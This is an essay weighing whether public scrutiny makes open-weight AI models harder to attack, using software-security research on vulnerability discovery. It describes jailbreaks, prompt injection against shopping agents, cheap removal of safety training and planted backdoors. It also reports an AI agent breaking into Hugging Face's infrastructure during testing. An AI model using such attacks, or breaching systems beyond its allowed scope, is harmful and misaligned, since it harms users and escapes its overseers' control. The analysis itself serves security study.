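# Does public scrutiny make open-weight AI models safer against attacks?

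## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers use their models only over the internet. Other companies, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, have published the weights of many of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can test, change and share these models. Supporters of open release argue that this exposure makes the models safer because outsiders will find the flaws and somebody will fix them. The argument comes from open-source software.

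Open-weight models are less like open-source software than the common phrase "open-source AI" suggests. Most releases give outsiders the model's weights but not the training data or training code that produced them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A few developers publish everything. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, call the results "fully transparent" models and give the American OLMo series and the Swiss Apertus as examples.

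After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of refusals and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This safety training makes refusal likely but does not reliably erase what the model has learned. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also filter its inputs and outputs. A developer that releases the weights can include the same filters, but users can simply switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

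A derivative is a model made from a released base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, for example to specialise a general chatbot in medicine. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Merging combines the weights of several models, and quantization stores them with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. People can also edit the weights directly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, derive from one another. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct derivatives, five were fine-tunes and the rest quantizations, and only two had derivatives of their own.

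### Four kinds of attack

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that makes the model do something its safety training should prevent, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. I group the two attacks because neither changes the weights and both also work on closed models. However, the owner of a shopping agent wants the flaw fixed, while a person jailbreaking a downloaded model does not, and the eventual victim of the jailbreak may never have used the model.

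Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away instead of searching for inputs that get around them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, put the cost of removing safeguards at under $200. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models, usually called uncensored models, specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The public has hardly any hidden flaw to discover here, because the attacker uses the same freedom to modify the model that makes open release attractive. Outside testers can measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, and perhaps help developers make removal harder.

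Malicious code in model files is a more familiar problem. A download may include ordinary programs, such as a script that loads the weights, and an attacker can add code to them that runs on the downloader's computer. Researchers have found such files on Hugging Face. Zingg and colleagues accept that the open-source argument applies here, because people can read this software. Safer file formats also help. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the chip maker NVIDIA names Safetensors, which stores weights in a way that rules out remote code execution.

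A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. An attacker can plant one by posting poisoned text on websites from which developers collect training data, and a few documents may be enough. An attacker can also alter the weights of a popular model and offer the copy under the original's name. Users can detect that swap by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original's, though not all of them know to do so. A backdoor in the original is much harder to find because testers who don't know the trigger see normal behaviour. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that nobody can detect even with access to the weights.

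### Linus's law and its use for AI

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux, the open-source operating system. Raymond's summary, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's law. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will characterise almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds had objected to an earlier wording because the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

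Raymond's explanation is that each user strains a program in a different place, so when a bug is subtle, many people searching in parallel are likely to include one who happens on an easy path to it. But in a section added three years later to the full essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond explained that reports from people who cannot read the source code tend not to be very useful. These people describe symptoms and seldom say how to reproduce them, whereas someone who knows the code can point to the faulty line. This is a problem for the AI version of the law, because people who download a model can inspect every weight, but there is no clear link between the weights and the model's behaviour.

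Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known use of the Linux comparison for AI in a 2024 statement accompanying a release of Meta's Llama models. He argued that open models could be safer than closed ones. Nobel and colleagues observe that this is a much bolder claim than saying the benefits of open models outweigh their risks. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta later kept its large Muse Spark model proprietary, then returned to open release in August 2026 with Glimmer, a series of models that learned from Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026).

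By then much of the industry had adopted the argument. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and improve the models over time. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Anthropic had not signed.

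The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, signed the letter and restated the case on 27 July in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It did so when it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that develops open security tools. The Foundation called openness "a security posture, not a liability", but conceded that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be difficult to trace. The letter's signatories had gone slightly further, conceding that such versions are difficult to "trace or reverse". They promise that many teams will find and fix vulnerabilities, but they do not explain how a fix would reach copies that nobody can trace. Both they and the Foundation rely on the analogy with software, and neither offers any measurement of whether scrutiny has made a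 model harder to attack.

Supporters often combine this claim with a different one, that open models help defenders protect other systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with a commercially hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions. NVIDIA takes the incident as a reminder that defenders need open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng moves from the same incident to the broader belief that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

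The incident is good evidence that a capable model under one's own control is useful in an emergency, but it is no evidence that public scrutiny had made GLM 5.2 harder to attack. A model could be very useful to defenders and still be trivial to jailbreak. Ng said GLM 5.2's advantage was that it had fewer guardrails.

### Five steps from a flaw to a safer copy

For public scrutiny to make the models in use safer, five things have to happen:

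1. People outside the developer look at the model.
2. They find flaws.
3. They report the flaws to somebody who can act on them.
4. Somebody repairs the flaws.
5. The repair reaches the copies in use.

Open release makes it easier to look for flaws and find them. Outside red teams, which deliberately attack a system to expose its flaws, can use the same tools on the same weights as a real attacker. Open release does much less for reporting, since someone who discovers a jailbreak may publish it, keep it for later use or tell nobody. A draft scheme from the Open Secure AI Alliance, called SAFE and now out for comment, would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected and turn recurring failures into shared controls.

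Critics see repair as the biggest difference between open-weight models and software. Zingg and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a simple and robust way to patch weights. Even a perfect patch would be hard to deliver, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the open-weight developer Z.AI, accept that updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them.

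Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that people look at the parts of a model that contain half its flaws, find half of those and report half of what they find. Suppose also that the developer repairs half of the reported flaws and that half of the copies receive each repair. Public scrutiny then removes one thirty-second of the original exposure, about 3 per cent. A larger crowd can examine more of the model and find more of its flaws. But even if it found every flaw, the figure would rise only to 12.5 per cent, because half would still be lost at each of the three remaining steps: reporting, repairing and updating copies.

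A weaker version of the claim avoids the delivery problem. Developers may learn from attacks on one model and build a more robust successor, which would fit the signatories' talk of improving models "over time". That would be a benefit, but it would not protect people who keep running the old model or a derivative of it.

### Two hypotheses and what would count against them

The first hypothesis is that widely used open models become more robust because many people attack them. It is a form of the popularity hypothesis, the idea that the number of people who use a piece of software affects its security. Researchers have studied this idea in software packages.

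Which models count as "widely used" depends on the measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, about twice the figure for Llama, and found that 69 per cent of new derivatives that February were based on Qwen. But on OpenRouter, a service through which people use hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model traffic in January. Download counts also include automated requests. The hypothesis is about how many people attack a model, which none of these figures measures.

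The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated set of attacks and a stated judge. The hypothesis would be less plausible if popular models failed as often as neglected ones of similar size, age and safety training. It would also be less plausible if new versions of a much-attacked family resisted the published jailbreaks but failed just as often against adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular model. A lower attack success rate for popular models would support the hypothesis less than it appears to, since their developers may also spend more on safety training.

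The second hypothesis is that little-known derivatives stay vulnerable because few people attack them. It is plausible that they get little scrutiny. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuned models often receive less rigorous evaluation than their base models, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, the standard documentation page. The hypothesis would be weakened if obscure derivatives resisted attacks as well as their base models. It would also be weakened if popular derivatives were just as vulnerable as obscure ones made in the same way, because the modification would then be the more likely cause. Modification could be the cause, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally erode safeguards. Uncensored models should be counted separately, because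 their makers removed the refusals on purpose and would not want them restored.

Lists of known flaws cannot settle either question, because people record flaws only where they look for them, a distortion called detection bias. A heavily tested model may therefore have a long list of known jailbreaks while an untested derivative has none. A fair comparison requires equal effort in attacking both.

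## When should finding flaws make a system safer at all?

Openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that these two effects cancel out under fairly ordinary assumptions. He based this on reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing.

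### Anderson's tie

Suppose a program has many flaws, and a random test triggers flaw number i with a small probability rᵢ. After t tests, the chance that nobody has found that flaw is about e^(−rᵢt). If developers remove each flaw as soon as a test exposes it, the chance that the next test fails is the sum over all the flaws:

E(t) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on the code's initial quality, and better code has a lower K. The total failure rate falls only as fast as K/t because some flaws are far easier to find than others. After t tests, testers have found nearly all the flaws that show up more often than once in t tests, while much rarer flaws hardly affect the failure rate yet. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that show up about once in t tests, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as much testing.

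Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Testing for time t then finds only as many flaws as testing for t/λ would with the source. The remaining flaws would give someone with the source a failure rate of λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t. Opening the code speeds up testers and attackers equally, so the rate is still K/t.

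In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a longer version of the argument, Anderson rejected some readers' conclusion that open systems are never safer than closed ones. The two tie when openness makes testing easier for attackers and defenders equally, but more testing (a larger t) still lowers the failure rate. Open release makes a model safer only if it brings in more testing by people who get flaws fixed, or helps those people more than it helps attackers.

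Anderson also compared Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. This fits poorly with the popularity hypothesis, since on the simple model Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. Reported vulnerabilities are a poor measure of security, but the comparison does show that having many users can't replace having good testers.

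### What breaks the tie

The result assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and that developers fix them at once. Anderson listed many ways in which real systems differ:

- Repairs take time. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers delay installing updates. Most network attacks at the time used flaws for which a patch already existed.
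- Vendors may not want to act. One of them used up a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.
- Hostile testers find more than evaluators whom the vendor pays. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who had no legal way to watch it put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.
- Testers look in different places. A program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then fail quickly when a second person tries it. This favours a large and varied crowd.
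- Volunteers avoid dull work. They are unlikely to examine the Linux drivers for smartcards as closely as an enemy government might.
- Programmers may take more care when they know that others will read their code, which would lower K.
- Flaws may be related. Banks had used the same kind of processor to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, with little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. But related flaws can also help defenders, who can build one tool against a whole type.

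Supporters of openness expect it to favour the defender eventually. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, distinguish a system's security, meaning the number and severity of its flaws, from its exposure, meaning the likelihood of a successful attack. They argue that publishing the source adds no flaws but makes existing ones easier to see, so exposure rises at first, then falls as users find flaws and share patches. Hoepman and Jacobs limit this argument to general-purpose computers and warn that different considerations may apply to embedded systems, whose software is often hard to patch.

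If nobody updates a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, flaws that defenders find after the download stay unfixed in that copy, while attackers can keep searching for flaws as long as it is in use. Embedded software has the same problem.

### Rescorla's doubt

Finding and fixing a flaw may achieve little even when the fix is available immediately. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla compared the effects of publishing a newly found flaw with those of keeping quiet about it.

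Publication tells attackers about the flaw at the same time as users, many of whom take months to install the fix. Call the damage from the resulting attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no damage unless an attacker also discovers it. In that case the attacker exploits it privately, causing damage C_priv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. If p is the probability of this rediscovery, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

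p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public attacks, p has to be above 80 per cent. Rescorla also showed that p can't be higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If people find only a few of a program's vast number of flaws, p is close to zero and publication does more harm than good.

The usual reply is that each repair leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. Rescorla tested this using a US government index of vulnerabilities, looking at four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). If repairs were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries should have slowed as each system aged, but there was no clear trend. Even on the reading most favourable to flaw-finding, the number of remaining flaws across the whole dataset halved only about every two and a half years.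 The data were rough, however, and Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were looking. Discoveries could have held steady because people were searching harder while fewer flaws remained.

Rescorla applied the argument only to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. In an email exchange with Rescorla that June, Ariel Waissbein likewise argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions.

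Whether finding a flaw makes a system safer also depends on whether the vendor can fix it without revealing it. Rescorla thought this was generally impossible for open-source software, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. It should be easier with language models, since a developer can train a new version against a privately reported jailbreak and the new weights won't plainly show what the jailbreak was. But publishing the jailbreak gives attackers something to use against every copy that still has the old weights.

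### Does the pool shrink?

Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's doubt with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If flaws weren't running out in OpenBSD, they were unlikely to be running out in systems whose developers cared less about security. For each flaw, the researchers searched the old source code to find the release that had introduced it. Their study covered 15 releases over 7.5 years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998.

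People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, and 87 of them were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Progress was slow, though, since the median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years. Of the seven reliability models that Ozment and Schechter tried, one fitted the data acceptably. By its estimate, people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end, which would mean about 129 at the start and some 42 still undiscovered.

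This is the best evidence here that scrutiny can reduce the number of flaws left to find, because it follows a fixed body of code. Its main weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Some of the decline could have come from people losing interest in old code.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and counted 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities. Known flaws per line of code kept falling with each release, although the newest releases look better partly because people have had less time to examine them. Newly written code did not become reliably safer. Firefox showed the same pattern.

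In *M-STAR*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) reached a gloomier view from Debian, a large collection of Linux software. Among packages with at least one reported vulnerability in a given year, the average number of vulnerabilities per package rose between 2001 and 2016. They compared finding vulnerabilities to scraping the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little. But people may have been searching harder, and developers kept adding code, so the rise doesn't show that any particular piece of code had an endless supply of flaws.

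OpenBSD also had an advantage that a family of language models may lack. At least 61 per cent of the code in the last release studied had not changed since the first, so old repairs stayed in place. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, every weight is new. The developer can reuse examples of past attacks in training, but has to test again whether those attacks fail.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

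Fixing a flaw can also make a system safer without noticeably reducing the number that remain, if an attacker was about to find that particular flaw. The think tank RAND studied a private collection of exploits for software flaws unknown to the vendors. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87 per cent of these flaws after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that the dataset was small and might not be typical.

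Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*, with 12.7 per cent across their whole dataset, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* gives a figure of 15 to 20 per cent within a year, which comes from an earlier version of this analysis.

These rates are low enough to matter in Rescorla's inequality. At 12.7 per cent, private exploitation would have to do nearly seven times as much damage as the public attacks before publication reduced the expected damage. At 5.7 per cent, it would have to do more than sixteen times as much. RAND's 14-year figure of 40 per cent lowers the requirement to one and a half times, and it may be the fairer figure, since an attacker can look for the flaw throughout the software's life.

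An average also hides differences between flaws. In the email exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that the bugs one person finds are very often ones that others are likely to find. Herr and colleagues offer some support for this, since more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. If everyone tends to find the same easy flaws, a crowd that fixes what it finds will tend to remove the flaws that attackers would have found next. All these figures date from 2017, when people did most of the searching. Finders who now use the same AI tools may find more of the same flaws.

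### Twenty flaws or twenty thousand

The number of flaws in a system affects both whether repairs noticeably reduce how many are left and how often different people find the same one. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, all equally easy to find, and defenders repair 15. If an attacker independently finds one of the original 20, there is a 25 per cent chance that it still works. If the system has 20,000 flaws, repairing 15 leaves that chance at 99.9 per cent, and defenders would have to repair 15,000 to reduce it to 25 per cent.

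| Flaws at the start | What each repair removes | Flaws left after 15 repairs | Chance that a random find still works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | One flaw | 5 | 25% |
| 20,000 | One flaw | 19,985 | 99.9% |
| 20,000, in 20 equal classes | A whole class of 1,000 | 5,000 | 25% |

Security researchers call flaws sparse in the first case and dense in the second. Anderson gave a more extreme example of dense flaws, in which a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker looking for any flaw will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, and the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about one in a thousand.

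The last row of the table shows how defenders can still win when there are many flaws. If one repair removes every flaw of a certain type, the number of types matters rather than the number of flaws.

### A program with infinitely many flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, take the case for dense flaws to its limit. They wrote a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, that starts with eleven functions, each containing a textbook flaw of a different class. Each run writes and compiles a new module with five more flaws, so after k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws. Since k can in principle grow without limit, so can the number of flaws.

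Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count the new flaws as separate vulnerabilities, though one could object that they are copies of the same five mistakes. They cite the rules of CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which count flaws in separate components separately. Each module is a separate component that can be fixed without changing the others, and each flaw needs a slightly different exploit.

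Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos prove that a program can generate an unlimited number of flaws, so the set of all possible software flaws is infinite. They say this resolves the debate over whether flaws are sparse or dense, but we can't infer from a program built to generate flaws how many there are in OpenBSD or Firefox. They concede that people may still be able to find and patch every flaw in a particular well-engineered program. They also stress that attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities, between 2.6 and about 6 per cent in the studies they cite.

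Their program is a good argument for counting classes of flaws. Each new module has five flaws, all from classes already present in the original eleven functions, so the infinite supply of flaws contains only eleven classes, and correcting five templates would stop it. Programmers can sometimes remove a whole class from real software too. Google and Microsoft have each traced about 70 per cent of their vulnerabilities to memory-handling errors, and the safe part of the language Rust prevents several of the most common kinds.

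### Which case does a language model resemble?

A language model's flaws are almost certainly dense if each prompt that works as a jailbreak counts as a separate flaw. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so even if only a tiny fraction of them work as jailbreaks, nobody could list them all. An attacker can also often reword a working prompt to get another that works. The second row of the table would apply to a developer who blocked known prompts one at a time.

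Safety training can fix many flaws at once. If people get forbidden answers by presenting their requests as scenes from a novel, a developer can train the model to refuse a few hundred such requests, and it may then refuse many others it was not trained on. A class here means a group of inputs that one repair blocks. If a model has a few dozen classes of jailbreak, public scrutiny could help developers find and fix a good part of them, even though the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

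Classes of jailbreak may be harder to eliminate than classes of software flaw. Rust's safe code makes certain errors impossible, whereas safety training only makes forbidden answers less likely. If training cuts a trick's success rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and nobody limits the number of attempts on a downloaded model. Attackers can also combine tricks. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, and a model that refuses both fictional requests and requests in an obscure language might still answer a fictional request in that language. New abilities, such as reading images, can also create new classes of jailbreak, much as new code introduces new flaws.

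Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a repair has fixed a whole class of flaws or only blocked the examples used in training. Adaptive attacks can help them tell the difference. If the number of remaining classes is shrinking, finding a working jailbreak should get harder with each version of a model, and bounty hunters should discover fewer new classes for the same effort.

The number of remaining classes of flaws matters most when the attacker can't train away the model's refusals, as in a prompt injection against someone else's shopping agent or a jailbreak of a model that another company hosts.

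## Are popular open-source packages less vulnerable than obscure ones?

If widely used software gets more scrutiny, and scrutiny leads to flaws being removed, popular software should have fewer flaws left than obscure software. Researchers can test this on open-source packages, because public records show how often each package is installed and which vulnerabilities have been reported in it. Popular packages have more reported vulnerabilities than obscure ones, but they may not contain more, since people can only report the vulnerabilities they find.

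### Nearly 400,000 PHP packages

The largest of these studies is Ruohonen and Ramadan's *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025). In December 2024, they collected data on 381,993 packages from Packagist, a repository of software written in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured each package's popularity in six ways. They counted its installs, the other packages that need it to run, and the other packages that suggest it. They also took three figures from the code-hosting site GitHub: how many users had starred the package, how many were watching it for changes, and how many had copied it to work on.

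Only 777 packages, or 0.2 per cent, had ever had a reported vulnerability. Of these, 433 had one and 93 had nine or more. The affected packages were more popular on average by all six measures. Ruohonen and Ramadan conclude that the popularity hypothesis holds, meaning that popular packages were more likely to have had a reported vulnerability, which is the opposite of what supporters of open release hope for.

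The link between popularity and reported vulnerabilities is weak. Ruohonen and Ramadan tried to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities in a package from the six popularity measures and the number of releases (published versions). Together, the seven measures explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between packages (adjusted R² = 0.045). Ruohonen and Ramadan think this is not so bad, given that 99.8 per cent of packages have no reported vulnerabilities.

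The regression also gave installs a negative coefficient. Among packages with the same number of stars, releases and so on, those with more installs tended to have fewer reported vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that use makes software safer, because packages with many installs usually also have many stars and releases. When measures overlap this much, the sign of a single coefficient is unreliable.

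The number of releases alone may explain much of the pattern. Ruohonen and Ramadan trained three standard classifiers to tell affected packages from unaffected ones, at first using only the number of releases. They scored each classifier by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of affected packages and the share of unaffected packages that it correctly identifies. Guessing scores 0.5. Because affected packages are rare, the researchers also tried four ways of rebalancing the training data. The table gives the best score from the four.

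| Classifier | Releases only | Releases and average popularity | Releases and all six popularity measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.820 |
| Boosted logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Random forest | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.825 |

Classifiers that used only releases did fairly well. Adding the average of the six popularity measures worsened every classifier's best score. Scores improved only when the classifiers could use the six measures separately, by 0.05 to 0.12. Popularity seems to add some information, but less than the simple comparison of averages suggests.

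It makes sense that packages with many releases would have more vulnerability reports. A new release often contains new code, which can have new flaws. A maintainer who publishes often is more likely to answer a report and issue a warning. Reports can also lead to more releases, because fixing a vulnerability usually takes a new one.

### How detection bias can reverse the ranking

Suppose there are 1,000 popular packages and 1,000 obscure ones, each with at most one flaw. In this invented example, 30 per cent of the popular packages have a flaw, and people find half of those flaws. Sixty per cent of the obscure packages have a flaw, but people find only 1 per cent of those flaws.

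| | Popular packages | Obscure packages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages with a flaw | 300 (30%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of flaws that somebody finds and reports | 50% | 1% |
| Packages with a reported flaw | 150 (15%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Packages with a flaw nobody has found | 150 (15%) | 594 (59.4%) |

The popular packages are half as likely as the obscure ones to have a flaw but 25 times as likely to have a reported one, so ranking the two groups by reports would put them in the wrong order. If maintainers fix every reported flaw, the last row shows what is left for attackers, and the obscure packages are about four times as likely to be vulnerable.

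The share of packages with a reported flaw is the share that have a flaw multiplied by the share of flaws that people find. The PHP data don't separate the two. A figure of 0.2 per cent could mean that 0.2 per cent of packages have a flaw and people find them all, or that 40 per cent have one and people find one in 200. Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt that many readers would believe the other 381,216 packages are free of flaws, and suggest that developers may simply be more likely to review a popular package.

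This means the PHP result can't count for or against Linus's law. Popular packages would have more reports if many people examined their code and found its flaws, at least until the flaws started to run out. They would also have more reports if they really were more vulnerable.

In 1999, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that publishing code makes it available for evaluation but doesn't mean that anybody has evaluated it. He repeated the warning in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020). Schneier said he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had heard of or evaluated. Because nobody had evaluated them, none would have had a reported vulnerability.

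Detection bias may also be growing. Ruohonen and Ramadan point out that some funders use popularity to choose which projects get grants, including money for security audits, and that researchers use it to choose packages for automated scans. Both practices make sense because a flaw in a popular package can harm more people, but they also add vulnerability reports for packages that already have many.

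### Debian and WordPress

Davies, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Perspectives on Bugs in the Debian Bug Tracking System*, suspected that a long list of bugs for a package in the Debian software collection might be a sign of popularity rather than poor quality. They listed the ten packages with the most bug reports among those written by Debian's own developers, and the ten with the most among those from elsewhere. Only six of these 20 were among Debian's 250 most popular packages, a result they called disappointing. Later papers, including Ruohonen and Ramadan's, still cite the study as evidence of a link between popularity and bug reports.

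Six out of 20 is a lot, because Debian had more than 25,000 packages and the top 250 made up only about 1 per cent of them. Twenty packages picked at random would usually include none of the top 250. However, the six included the Linux kernel, a web browser and the OpenOffice suite, which are also very large programs. They may have had more bug reports because they had more code.

Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality*, found a clearer pattern in more than 13,000 Debian packages, with more defects reported in the more popular ones. They sorted the packages by popularity into five groups of equal size. The median number of reported defects rose from 3 in the least popular group to 6, 8, 12 and finally 31 in the most popular. The number varied widely among popular packages, some of which had few reports, but unpopular packages almost never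 had many. They concluded that popularity limits how many defects people report, an effect they called popularity bias.

The pattern also remained when they compared only recent use with recently fixed defects, which removes most of the advantage old packages get from having had more time to collect reports. It was weaker, but still present, when they counted only reports from Debian's own developers. But they didn't account for package size or complexity, and they counted every kind of defect, most of which probably had nothing to do with security.

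WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, allows a comparison of security between plugins, the extensions that thousands of different developers write for it. In *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins*, Ruohonen (2018) found 2,629 vulnerabilities in 1,657 of the more than 55,000 plugins available. Ruohonen puts the affected share at about 5 per cent, but 1,657 out of 55,000 is 3 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the number of vulnerabilities, rather than affected plugins, by the total number of plugins.

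Ruohonen then looked only at the affected plugins and asked which had more than one vulnerability. The probability was about 0.445 higher for plugins with over 100,000 installs than for those with fewer than 100. Every plugin in this comparison had at least one known flaw, so all of them had received some attention, but people probably kept looking at the popular ones. Ruohonen interprets the result as an effect of demand, because people have little reason to search for flaws in a plugin that hardly anyone uses.

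According to Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025), the number of disclosed WordPress vulnerabilities rose by 68 per cent in a single year. The code is unlikely to have got that much worse in a year, so people were probably searching harder. Software with fewer than 10,000 active installations accounted for 58 per cent of the total. Little-used plugins clearly have flaws, but we can't tell from that percentage whether they have more on average than popular ones without knowing how many plugins are that small.

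### Using the same tool on every package

One way to avoid detection bias is to examine every package with equal effort instead of relying on reports. Siavvas, Jankovic and colleagues did this for Java, another programming language, in *Is Popularity an Indicator of Software Security?* (2018). They took the 20 most popular Java libraries that their tools could analyse, about two million lines of code in all, and ran FindBugs on each. FindBugs is a program that searches compiled code for suspicious patterns without running it. The researchers then ranked the libraries by warnings per thousand lines and compared that ranking with the number of downloads.

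The more popular libraries tended to be slightly less secure, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between popularity and security. But the p-value was 0.45, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong almost half the time. Siavvas and colleagues concluded that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security.

Siavvas and colleagues treated every library alike, but their sample was too small, and its libraries too similar, to support firm conclusions. With 20 libraries, only a correlation of about 0.45 or more would have been statistically significant. All 20 were also among the most popular Java libraries, so the comparison provides very little evidence about obscure ones. FindBugs warnings are also a rough substitute for vulnerabilities, because the tool raises many false alarms and the study included its warnings about performance.

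A larger study of general software quality had a similar result. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2014) measured how often 55,191 open-source Java projects used each of 2,406 components. According to Siavvas and colleagues, the components' popularity had a negligible correlation with their defects per line of code.

Ruohonen and Ramadan say they failed to replicate the Java result, but the two studies measured different things. The PHP study counted the vulnerabilities reported in each package, while the Java study counted a tool's warnings per thousand lines of code. Both results could be right. If popular packages are larger and more people examine them, but their code is about as good as other code, they will have more reported vulnerabilities and a similar number of warnings per line.

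### Many programmers in one file

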